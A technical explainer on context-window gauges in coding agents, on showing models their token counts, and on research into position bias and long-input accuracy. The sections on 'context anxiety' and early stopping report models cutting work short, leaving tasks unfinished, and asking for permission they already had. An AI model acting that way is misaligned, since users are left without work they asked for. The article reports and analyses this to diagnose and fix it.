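Claude Code's most flexible display is the status line, a row at the bottom of the terminal that shows the output of a script the user chooses. Claude Code passes the script session data, including the percentage of the context window used, the token counts, the estimated cost and the state of the prompt cache. Users who don't want to write a script can type `/statusline` with a description in plain English, and Claude Code writes one. The script runs locally and uses no tokens.

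One of the sample scripts colours the bar green below 70%, yellow from 70% and red from 90%. These are percentages of the model's window, so red begins at 180,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window and at 900,000 in a million-token window. The scripts' bars have ten blocks and round down, so in a million-token window the bar looks empty until the session reaches 100,000 tokens.

`/context` shows how much of the window the system prompt, tool definitions, memory files, messages and other parts use. This breakdown is more useful than the total for deciding what to remove. If tool definitions take up 40% of the window, compacting the conversation will not free that space, but disconnecting a service that provides them will.

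Codex users can type `/status` to see the active model, current token usage and remaining context, or use `/statusline` to keep a live counter in the footer.

Other coding agents display the same quantity in different forms. In 2025, Cursor's chat panel showed the share of the window used, and Cline had a bar showing the tokens in use and the size of the window. Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, printed the percentage remaining beside the model's name. In early 2026, GitHub Copilot's chat in Visual Studio Code gained an indicator that shows a breakdown by category when the user hovers over it. Developers revise these displays often, sometimes switching between "used" and "left", so the label is worth checking after each update.

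Showing usage is harder for an editor that hosts agents from several companies, because each agent reports it in its own way. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting coding agents to editors, would add a common message, marked as unstable, that contains the context-window state and, if the agent can calculate it, the cost. This would standardize the reporting format, but each agent would still choose which window size and token count to report.

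### Documented errors

Several errors listed in Codex's change log came from a wrong denominator, as with the GPT-5 window in 2025. Until a fix in February 2026, recorded in *codex-protocol*, Codex did not update the window size in its usage data when the user switched to another model. If a session with 110,000 tokens moved from a window of 258,400 to one of 121,600, the old denominator would give 60% left and the correct one 11%. The user would have 11,600 tokens left, but the displayed percentage would imply about 148,000.

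Vaughan warns of a related problem for people who use the model through Amazon Bedrock or another custom endpoint. Codex may have different model data for these services and fall back to the wider window. The percentage is then correct, but it is measured against a limit the user didn't expect.

Codex also used to treat the rejection of a prompt that was too long for the model as a dropped connection, so it resent the same prompt, which could only fail again. In October 2025, according to *core-agent-ide/codex-rs/protocol*, it began to pass the error to the user and mark the window as full.

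Codex's method for marking the window as full can fail in long sessions. The code sets the session's running total to the window size, then sets the latest response's count to the window size minus the previous running total, or to zero if that is negative. A long session's running total passes the window size early, reaching 2.1 million tokens in the twenty-request session described earlier, so the latest count becomes zero. Any part of Codex that reads this count, as the gauge's formula does, would then treat the window as empty just after the model had rejected the prompt as too long.

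This may cause a bug that Vaughan mentions. Users who set their own window size reported that the counter reset after the first overflow and that automatic compaction stopped working.

An editor connected to Codex receives token usage as notifications, but at first it got none when the user resumed an old session or branched off from one. git.halfakop.ru's *codex message processor* describes the fix, in which Codex sends the saved usage figure once, right after the session reopens. The developers kept this notification separate from normal usage reports so that a later resume would not count the old tokens twice.

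Errors in the numerator, such as those from Codex formerly counting screenshots as text, usually disappear with the next usage record, but a wrong window size persists until someone fixes the model data or the setting. This error is most harmful near the limit, when users rely on the gauge most.

### What a correct gauge leaves out

The main gauge covers only the main agent's context window, so it leaves out what subagents read in theirs. If a user launches four subagents that each read 150,000 tokens, the main gauge might rise by only one percentage point, although the subagents have read 600,000 tokens in total. Vaughan notes that Codex has no combined view of the tokens used by a parent session and its subagents.

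Claude Code's agent panel lists a token count for each subagent. Since version 2.1.205, a script can also read each subagent's window size and calculate a percentage for each row. The default row shows only the count, which users can't interpret without knowing the window size, because 150,000 tokens is 75% of a 200,000-token window but 15% of a million-token one. A subagent can come close to its own limit while the main gauge stays low.

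The gauge doesn't show price thresholds either. According to Vaughan, Codex gave no warning as a GPT-5.6 session approached 272,000 input tokens, above which a higher price applies to the whole request. Cached tokens count toward this threshold. At $5 per million input tokens, an uncached prompt of 271,000 tokens costs about $1.36 and one of 273,000 costs $2.73. Under the July limit, a session would normally compact before reaching the threshold. With the window raised to 1,050,000 tokens, the gauge still shows 74% left when the price doubles.

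Users can also mistake other figures for context usage. Claude Code's status data includes the percentage of the five-hour and weekly usage allowances that a subscriber has used, which does not measure how full the window is. Codex's code formats a token-usage summary line whose "total" leaves out cached input. If the cache always works, this total stays close to the number of tokens in the window, because each call adds only the new text. A cache miss makes the total larger. In the twenty-request example, a complete miss on the last call raises the uncached input from 200,000 to 390,000 tokens, while the window still holds 200,000.

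A compacted session can show nearly the same percentage as a new one. In the simulated Claude Code session, the gauge would show 4% of a 200,000-token window at the start and 5% after `/compact`, although the model no longer has the exact code and test output it had read.

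## Does it help to tell the model how full its window is?

The gauge in a coding agent is for the user. The model gets the count only if the provider or the harness writes it into the prompt, and it is unclear whether this improves the work. Controlled tests with a related limit, the number of tool calls, found small gains in accuracy. The evidence on the context window itself is mostly anecdotal, and the most common complaint is that the model ends its work too early.

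### Messages that the API inserts

Anthropic calls its version of this feature context awareness. According to Anthropic's current documentation, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 have it, both with 200,000-token windows. The API writes the window size into the system prompt of every request and adds a line after each tool call, such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". Developers don't have to turn it on or send any extra data.

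None of the four current Claude models receives these messages. Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, so only Haiku 4.5 still receives them there. In mid-2026 Anthropic's documentation also listed Sonnet 4.6, and the example was "Token usage: 35000/1000000; 965000 remaining". There is no explanation in the current documentation for the shorter list.

### Adding the count with a hook

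Claude Code users can supply the number themselves through hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at set points in a session. For example, hesreallyhim's *context-awareness* plugin wraps the user's status-line script to save the percentage to a file at every update, and its hooks copy the percentage into the prompt.

Each time the user sends a message, the plugin adds the percentage of the window used, the change since the last turn, the average use per tool call and an estimate of the calls left. In one example, the window is 32% full and each call has averaged about 0.38%, so the estimate is (100 − 32) / 0.38, or about 179 calls. After tool calls, the plugin adds only the percentage used, at every tenth call while the window is less than 25% full and at every call once it is at least 70% full.

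The estimate is rough because one large file can use as much space as dozens of ordinary calls. It also assumes the session can run to 100%. The plugin's documentation describes the percentage as already adjusted for automatic compaction, but Anthropic's formula, given earlier, divides by the full window. If compaction starts at 95%, about 166 calls remain in the example.

The plugin also tells the model how to behave at each level. From 50% it should search files before reading them, from 80% it should suggest a fresh session for substantial new work, and from 90% it should wrap up. A model that stops early with this plugin may simply be following instructions.

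### Task budgets limit the work

A task budget is a token allowance for everything the model does in response to one user message, including its thinking, tool calls, tool results and final text. The API shows the model a running countdown. Anthropic's *Task budgets* works through an example with a budget of 100,000 tokens:

| Request | New tokens counted | Budget left |
| --- | --- | ---: |
| 1 | 5,000 of thinking and a tool call | 95,000 |
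| 2 | 2,800 of tool output, 4,000 of thinking and a second call | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 of tool output, 6,000 of final report | 81,000 |

The budget counts each token once, however often the harness resends it. In a short run like this one, the 19,000 tokens spent are also roughly what the run adds to the window. The two figures differ after compaction, which shortens the conversation but doesn't restore the budget. If the harness compacts the conversation after a run has spent 45,000 of its 128,000 tokens, the window may then hold only a few thousand tokens, while at most 83,000 remain in the budget.

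A new user message starts a new budget, but the countdown currently includes earlier turns that are still in the context. If a session already holds 50,000 tokens, a 64,000-token budget could therefore leave only about 14,000 for new work.

The budget is advisory, and the model may exceed it to finish an action. The minimum is 20,000 tokens. Anthropic advises developers to measure how many tokens their tasks use without a budget and to set the first budget near the 99th percentile, so that it restrains only the runs that use the most tokens. All four current Claude models support task budgets in beta, but Claude Code does not.

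### What the model could do with the number

In its older documentation, Anthropic compared working without a token count to competing in a cooking show without a clock. A model that has the count can, when space is short, search a long file instead of reading all of it. It can also save notes before compaction removes the details, and keep working when there is plenty of room. Anthropic says it trained the context-aware models to use the count to persist "until the very end" of a task.

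Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how the company adapted its coding agent, Devin, to the model. Sonnet 4.5 ran many tool calls in parallel early in a session and became more cautious as the window filled. It also wrote notes to files without being asked, and it wrote more of them near the end of the window.

The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and Devin performed worse when it relied on them alone, without Cognition's own summaries. In some sessions the model spent more tokens writing summaries than solving the problem.

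### Ending the work too soon

Cognition also found that Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it appeared to be near the end of its window, even with plenty of room left. The company called this "context anxiety". A reminder at the start of the prompt didn't stop it, so Cognition repeated the reminder at the end.

A better fix was to turn on the one-million-token window, then in beta, and cap actual use at 200,000 tokens. Devin then worked normally. If the API's messages were based on the larger window, a session with 150,000 tokens would have shown 850,000 remaining instead of 50,000. The amount of text was the same, so the apparent limit, rather than the session's length, seems to have caused the early stopping.

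Cognition reports that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, giving figures that were very precise but wrong. This is strange because the model receives an exact count after every tool call, and Cognition doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described the same behaviour in a 2026 article on harnesses for long-running agents. Compaction alone didn't keep Sonnet 4.5 on track in long tasks, so the harness had to clear the window completely and start a new agent from a written handoff. This worked, but it made the harness more complex, slowed each run and used more tokens.

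A count of remaining tokens can mislead a model because it doesn't show what the harness will do at the limit. With automatic compaction, "20,000 remaining" means that the harness will soon summarize the context and the task can continue. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends explaining this in the prompt. Its sample text says that the window will be compacted automatically and instructs the model to save its progress as the limit approaches and never to stop a task early because of the token budget.

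These accounts are useful, but they are not measurements. Cognition does not report completion rates with and without its workaround. The 12% gain it reports on an internal coding evaluation comes from the whole rebuild of Devin, including the new model.

### Do newer models still do it?

Rajasekaran found that Opus 4.5 "largely removed that behavior", and he dropped the resets and ran the agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes a little further, describing the behaviour as gone and the resets as "dead weight".

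Opus 4.5 is on neither the old nor the current list of models that receive the token messages, so the comparison changes both the model and whether it sees a countdown. Opus 4.5 may have stopped ending work early because it no longer saw a countdown, because it is a different and perhaps better-trained model, or both.

The behaviour of a later model gives some support to the countdown explanation. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or trims its own work. This happens most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the count if they can, and otherwise to add a reassurance that begins "You have ample context remaining."

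Fable 5 also supports task budgets, which are countdowns too. Developers set them to make the model use less and finish in time, so a shorter piece of work is the intended result. When developers show the model how full its window is, they usually want the whole task done, so shortening the work is a fault.

Early stopping still occurs in the newest models, but its cause is less clear. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that the model sometimes ends a turn by describing the next step instead of taking it, or by asking for permission it already has. The suggested prompt includes "Do not stop because the context or session is long", but Anthropic doesn't attribute the behavior to a fear of running out of space. Its prompting guides also cover finishing long tasks for Fable 5.2 and early stopping in long agent prompts for Haiku 5.5. Anthropic ties early stopping to a visible token count only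 for Fable 5.

### Controlled tests

The best controlled evidence comes from web-search agents with a limit on tool calls. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a search tool and a tool for opening pages, with at most 100 calls to each. One version showed the agents how many calls they had used and had left after every tool result, and the other did not. They ran each combination three times, and the table gives the average percentage of correct answers without and with the count.

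| Model | BrowseComp (1,266 questions) | BrowseComp-ZH (289 questions, Chinese) | HLE-Search (200 questions) |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 → 14.6 | 31.5 → 32.9 | 20.5 → 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 → 10.7 | 26.5 → 28.7 | 14.7 → 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 29.1 → 31.1 | 20.5 → 23.0 |

Accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, and 2.6 points on HLE-Search is only about five questions. Because accuracy rose every time, a small real effect is still likely.

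Agents without a budget count tended to stop too early. With 100 calls allowed per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 14 searches and 1.4 opened pages per BrowseComp question, and it stopped with room left in both its budget and its window. In this case, the count helped. With a limit of 10 calls per tool, it raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, as the agent made slightly more searches and opened nearly twice as many pages. That was about the same accuracy as the 12.6% the agent reached without a count at a limit of 100, and each question cost 6.8 cents instead of 9.9.

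The study has two limits as evidence about context usage. It tracks tool calls rather than window space, and nothing in its setup compacts the conversation when the calls run out. The agents that saw the count also received a short guide on how to use tools at each budget level, and every status block included advice to make the best use of what was left. The gain may therefore come partly from this advice.

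A smaller experiment tested a token limit directly, though for a single answer. Wondering About AI's *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* (2026) reports 250 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on five tasks, such as fixing bugs and renaming functions across 13 files. In 50 of the calls, the prompt said that about 500 tokens remained for the response, although no such limit applied. All 50 answers were correct, as were those in the control runs. On the planning task, the plan was about 35% shorter relative to the code.

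When the author instead imposed a 250-token limit without mentioning it, the model couldn't plan for it as it could for a stated limit. The service cut off 82% of the answers, and only 56% were correct. The author scored the answers by automatic pattern matching, with at most ten runs per task in each condition. None of the runs was a long agent session in which the model tracked how full its window was, which is where Cognition and Anthropic saw the problems.

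To plan, an agent needs both an accurate count and an estimate of how much the remaining work will use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates with five frontier agents in four environments. At each step, the agent had to give a lower and an upper bound on the budget it still needed, and to raise an alert if it was unlikely to finish. Agents that were better at the tasks were only somewhat better at the estimates, with a correlation of about 0.35. The paper also found that training can improve this skill, so later models may make better use of a count than Sonnet 4.5 did.

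## Does it matter where in the context a fact stands?

Position matters, though much less in simple tests than it did in 2023. Language models tend to use a fact best when it is near the start or end of the input and worst when it is in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". In the original experiments, moving a single passage could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A similar test of GPT-5.2 found a gap of about two points, but some models still show large drops in accuracy on harder tests.

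### The 2023 experiments

The name comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave models 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens each, followed by one of 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The rest were distractors, text that resembles the needed fact but is wrong or irrelevant. For these, the researchers used the passages that a search system ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. They moved the answer passage to different places in the list and left everything else unchanged. A response counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

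The models tested were GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3, each in a standard and a long-window version, and two open models, MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages, which come to about 2,900 tokens for GPT-3.5. The last two columns give the scores with no passages and with only the passage containing the answer.

| Model | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Answer passage only |
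| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy has the clearest U shape, with 22 points between its best and worst positions. It scored lower with the answer in the tenth passage than with no passages. With 30 passages, the long-window version fell below its no-passage score of 56.0% at all five positions tested between the first and the last, with a low of 50.5%. This may be partly because the prompt told the model to use only the search results, which discouraged it from answering from memory.

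The U-shaped accuracy curve is less typical of the other models. Accuracy varied with the fact's position by less than five points for Claude-1.3 and MPT, and LongChat was mostly more accurate when the fact was near the start.

The second task used almost no natural language. The input was a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the identifier paired with a given key. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect. The long-window GPT-3.5 got only 45.6% right at its worst position with 300 pairs (about 15,000 tokens). Putting the key before the list as well as after it raised GPT-3.5's score to 100%. The same change barely helped with the Wikipedia passages, where the model has to judge which text answers the question instead of finding an exact match.

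Liu and colleagues also tested simpler explanations for the U shape. It remained when they shuffled the distractors and said in the prompt that the order was random, and when they replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages. GPT-4 scored higher than the other models but had the same curve. Instruction training wasn't the cause either, because the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was nearly 10 points for the base version of MPT-30B and about 4 for the instruction-trained version.

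### Why the edges have an advantage

Language models process their input in layers. In each layer, every token receives information from itself and the tokens before it, while causal masking blocks information from later tokens. Attention weights, which add up to 1, determine how much each token contributes. The model predicts the next token from the information the last token has received.

Causal masking favours the start. Take four tokens that each spread their attention evenly over everything they can see. After one layer, the last token is a quarter of each, but the second token is already half made of the first, and the third token is one-third made of it. In the second layer the last token averages these mixtures, so the first token's share is

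(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 52%.

The shares of the other three tokens are 27%, 15% and 6%.

Residual connections give extra weight to the end of the context. They add each layer's result to the token's existing content, so the last token keeps much of its own. If every layer keeps half of the old content and takes half from attention, then after two layers the last token's content in a four-token context comes 26%, 19%, 16% and 39% from the four tokens in order, which is a U shape even though the network has learned nothing.

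The example is a small case of the model in Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*. There, each layer multiplies the tokens by the matrix

*N* = (1 − *α*)*I* + *αM*,

where *I* leaves every token as it is, *M* averages each token with all earlier ones, and *α* is the weight on attention (0.5 in the example). Chowdhury compared the prediction with a real network, Qwen2-0.5B, filled with random weights. The measure was influence, or how strongly a small change to an input token changes the final output. Over 2,048 tokens, the highest influence was about 100 times the lowest. In the trained version of the same network the ratio was about 1,000, so ordinary training had deepened the valley. Influence isn't accuracy, though, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that it is. A trained model can still learn to give a passage in the middle a large weight when it matches the question.

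Trained models also depend on position encodings, which supply the word order that attention alone ignores. The common rotary type makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens and tends to favour nearby text, which biases the model toward the end of the context. Removing it from the untrained Qwen2 network made almost no difference, but Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) report in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that it does matter after training. Their theory combines causal masking, residual connections and position encodings. Across 30 combinations of trained models and datasets, its average error in predicting each position's influence was 0.09. An earlier theory without residual connections had an error of 0.62 and predicted that in very deep networks all influence would collapse onto the first token. The new theory fits the data closely, but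 the researchers did not change any of the proposed causes and measure whether accuracy at each position changed.

### What happens when researchers change a cause

Many trained models give the first few tokens far more attention than their content warrants, a pattern called an attention sink. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a different paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, tested its role in small models trained from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. Models trained to recall the whole list began at its start, while those trained to recall only the last few words did best near the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks did better at the start and end than in the middle. When the researchers disrupted the attention sinks, the bias toward the start disappeared and recall of the whole list got worse, but recall of the last words didn't change.

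The advantage for words at the end therefore came from the training task, and the advantage for words at the start depended on attention sinks. A larger model, Llama-3.2 1B, recalled almost every word regardless of position, so this training does not always produce a U-shaped recall curve.

The most direct test of training data is by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*. They start from what an ideal reader would learn about the place of the answer:

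chance that the answer is in place *j* ∝ *π*(*j*) × *F*₁(document) / *F*₀,*ⱼ*(document)

Here *π*(*j*) is how often the answer was in place *j* during training, *F*₁ is how likely an answer passage is to look like this document, and *F*₀,*ⱼ* is how likely a distractor in place *j* is to look like it. Search systems put the most convincing distractors first. Suppose 80% of answer passages look like a given document, compared with 40% of distractors in first place and 10% of those in last place. The ratio *F*₁/*F*₀,*ⱼ* is then 2 in first place and 8 in last place, so the model learns to give early passages less weight. If the training data puts the answer in a random place and shuffles the distractors, a passage's position carries no information about whether it is the answer.

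The experiments support this. After fine-tuning on passages in search order, Vicuna-7B, an open model, answered 53.3% of questions correctly when the passage containing the answer came first and 67.5% when it came last. After fine-tuning on shuffled passages, it answered 62.2% and 65.3% correctly. The researchers' full method also trains the model to give the answer it would give if it saw only the passage containing the answer. The table shows Vicuna-7B's results on 735 held-out questions with 20 passages each, scored by another model.

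| Vicuna-7B | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Before | 58.0 | 49.1 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 58.0 |
| After | 55.1 | 57.0 | 61.1 | 64.5 | 65.7 |

The dip in the middle disappeared after training on about 2,300 examples, which took less than an hour on one GPU. Accuracy at the worst position also rose in all six models tested, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Training can therefore overcome the architectural bias toward the start and end of the context, at least in models of this size and with inputs of a few thousand tokens.

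After retraining, Vicuna-7B still favored passages near the end of the context, which Ma and colleagues traced to its rotary position encoding. When they changed the encoding to make passages appear closer together, the retrained model's accuracy varied less with position. The same change widened the original model's accuracy gap between the middle of the context and its two ends, so adjusting position encodings without retraining doesn't fix low accuracy in the middle.

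The evidence on causal masking is weaker because it comes from comparing networks that also differ in other ways. In Salvatore and colleagues' experiments, a network that reads its input in both directions recalled all positions about equally well, while one that reads from left to right recalled the start best. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of Flan-UL2, which also reads in both directions, varied by only 1.9 points with the fact's position when the input fit within the 2,048 tokens used in training. On longer inputs, accuracy was lower for facts in the middle than for those near the start or end.

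### Do newer models still lose the middle?

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar 20-passage test on newer models, with 500 questions in each of four languages. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions, without extended reasoning.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
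| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most of the curves still had a slight U shape, but the gaps were far smaller than GPT-3.5's 22 points. GPT-5.2's English gap was about ten questions out of 500. Because the gap is the best of five scores minus the worst, chance alone would produce a small one even in a model with no preference for any position. Part of the improvement may come from an easier test, which used random passages as distractors instead of the closest search results. But random distractors did not remove the U shape in the older models in 2023, so the models have probably improved too.

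Accuracy varied even less with position when a model reasoned at length before answering. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. Without reasoning, the model failed to reconcile conflicting passages in 38% of them and missed the most relevant passage in 28%. Similar or contradictory passages may therefore account for much of the remaining problem.

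Strong distractors can also hide the effect of position. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) studied complete retrieval systems, which search a collection and put the results in the prompt. For more than 60% of the questions, the top ten results included at least one highly distracting passage. A favoured position helps such a passage as much as it helps the right one, so the net effect of position was marginal. Arranging passages to suit the model's position bias worked no better than shuffling them.

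The largest recent drops appear when the whole problem is in the middle. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed school-level maths problems inside filler text. With 64,000 tokens of input, the scores were:

| Model | Problem at the end | Problem in the middle | Problem in both places |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Qwen | 94% | 0% | 84% |
| MiMo | 96% | 8% | 96% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% | 56% | 78% |

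All of these models could solve the problems, so the drop shows that position can still determine whether a model succeeds or fails completely. Unlike the 2023 test, this one buries the task itself, not just a fact needed for it, so a model may fail because it does not notice that it has a problem to solve. On a second benchmark, ARC, all nine models did worse with the question in the middle, by 6 to 40 points, but only Qwen's drop was statistically significant.

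The position with the lowest accuracy can depend on how full the window is. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. It placed a short passage at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text and filled between 6% and 100% of the window. The dip in accuracy in the middle was strongest when the input filled no more than half the window. Beyond that, accuracy at the start fell to or below that in the middle, while accuracy at the end held up. With a full window, Llama-3-70B reasoned best about facts at the end, then the middle, then the start. *HELMET* (2024) similarly found that, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, accuracy was often higher for facts in the middle than at the start.

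Veseli and colleagues also separated finding a fact from reasoning with it by pairing each puzzle with a simple question about one of the facts it depended on. Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82% of the puzzles when it answered the simple question correctly and 38% when it didn't. Position made much less difference among puzzles where the model had found the fact, so most of the position effect in these multi-step questions comes from failing to find a fact.

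### Position in an agent session

The harness adds each new item to the end of the history, so the startup material stays at the beginning and earlier findings move further from the end with each step.

A fact at token *p* in a window holding *n* tokens has a relative position of *p*/*n*. A file that the agent reads at token 10,000 is at the end of the context when it arrives, halfway through when the session reaches 20,000 tokens, and a tenth of the way in at 100,000. It never reaches the start, because the system prompt is there. In the simulated Claude Code session described earlier, the four source files that the agent read to fix the login bug end up roughly 36% to 67% of the way through the 22,225 tokens. The user's original request is just before them, at about 35%.

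The results above suggest that when the window is less than half full in such a session, the model uses findings from earlier steps least reliably. In a fuller window, it may use the project instructions at the start least reliably, if the pattern Veseli and colleagues found in open models also holds for the larger windows of current agents.

This is an inference from tests with a single prompt, and there is little evidence from agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that agents can fail to use evidence that is still in their window, but it cites the 2023 effect as an example instead of measuring it. *STAPO* (2026) describes a small agent, built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose task in a simulated house was to look at a CD under a desk lamp. The agent picked up a CD at about step 21 and then wandered to a bed, so it may have forgotten the goal. But position can't explain why it later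 repeated the action it had taken one step before, because that action was near the end of its input, where models usually do best.

The harness can reduce the risk by repeating important text at the end, as Cognition did with its reminder to Sonnet 4.5. In the maths test, repeating the problem at the end restored most or all of the lost accuracy. Compaction also moves the findings it keeps back near the end, because the summary comes after the startup material and only new messages follow it.

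Deleting the middle of the history is a poor remedy. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that text a model has trouble using may still contain the answer, and the model is certain to fail if that text is deleted. Position can also matter before the model reads anything. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes harnesses that keep only the first part of a long tool result, so fields that appear later are lost. Codex removes the middle instead, which keeps an error message on the last line of a log but loses one halfway through.

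## Does a longer input lower accuracy by itself?

Length alone lowers accuracy only slightly when a model just has to find one fact, and most of the loss in realistic tests comes from what the added text contains. Real inputs usually gain competing material as they grow, so accuracy still tends to fall. Roig (2026) tested 26 open-weight models on questions about documents and found a median drop in accuracy of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens (*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*). Researchers still disagree about whether length also weakens reasoning when nothing in the input distracts the model.

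### Why near-perfect needle scores misled

A needle test hides a fact in long filler text and asks the model to find it. Greg Kamradt published the best-known version in 2023, using essays by the investor Paul Graham as filler. Leading models soon scored close to 100%, which led many people to believe that they could use their whole window equally well.

A model can pass most needle tests by finding the question's words in the text and copying what follows. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid the sentence "The secret code of the river is 4821" in neutral text and asked for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, got 96–100% right at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The same model, with no filler, answered just 59% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. A near-perfect needle score is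 therefore poor evidence that a model can reason about a long input.

Later benchmarks were harder. RULER (2024) added questions about sets of documents, along with tasks that require tracing a value through several steps or combining information from the whole input. Many models with advertised windows of 32,000 tokens or more did poorly at 32,000 tokens.

*NOLIMA* (2025) removed most of the words shared by the question and the needle. In one example, the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. At 32,000 tokens, 10 of the 12 models tested scored less than half their short-input scores. GPT-4o's score fell from 99% to 70%.

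More recent papers have used both benchmarks. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o on RULER in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for two small open models on both benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
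| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-4o, RULER QA1 | 90.4 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER QA1 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, RULER QA1 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NOLIMA | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, NOLIMA | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 | – |

At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B kept 88% of its 4,000-token score on RULER but only 13% on NOLIMA. The rate at which a model loses accuracy with length depends too heavily on the test to be given as a single number.

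### Chroma's tests of 18 models

The term "context rot" comes from a June 2025 Hacker News comment by a user called Workaccount2, who used it to describe output that gets worse as the context grows, especially if the context contains many "distractions and dead ends". The user said this began at around 100,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5. Willison (2025) quoted the comment on his blog, and a month later the company Chroma used the term as the title of a technical report.

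Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Its needle tests used eight input lengths and eleven needle positions, and the report gives most of the results as charts without numbers. Chroma published its code, but it sells retrieval software, which searches a collection for passages to put in a prompt, so it benefits if customers believe that long prompts work badly.

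The researchers first varied how closely the needle resembled the question. They wrote eight needles for each of two kinds of filler, Graham's essays and research papers, and measured similarity with embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. On short inputs, the better models found even the least similar needles. As the input grew, accuracy fell sooner for needles less similar to the question.

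Chroma attributes this to input length, since only the amount of filler changed while the needle and question stayed the same. But the researchers had written the needles to match the filler's most common topic, so longer filler also contained more sentences that looked like the needle. The needle's position made no notable difference in this test, so the "lost in the middle" effect does not explain the result.

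The next test added distractors to an easy needle. One gave a writing tip from a college professor instead of a classmate, and another gave the classmate's worst advice instead of the best. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew with input length. When they failed, Claude models often declined to answer, while GPT models tended to give a confident wrong answer.

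Chroma then shuffled the sentences of the filler. All 18 models did better with the shuffled text than with the coherent essay, even though a needle should stand out more in the essay. Chroma has no explanation for this. Shuffling barely changes the number of tokens, so length can't be the only thing that affects accuracy.

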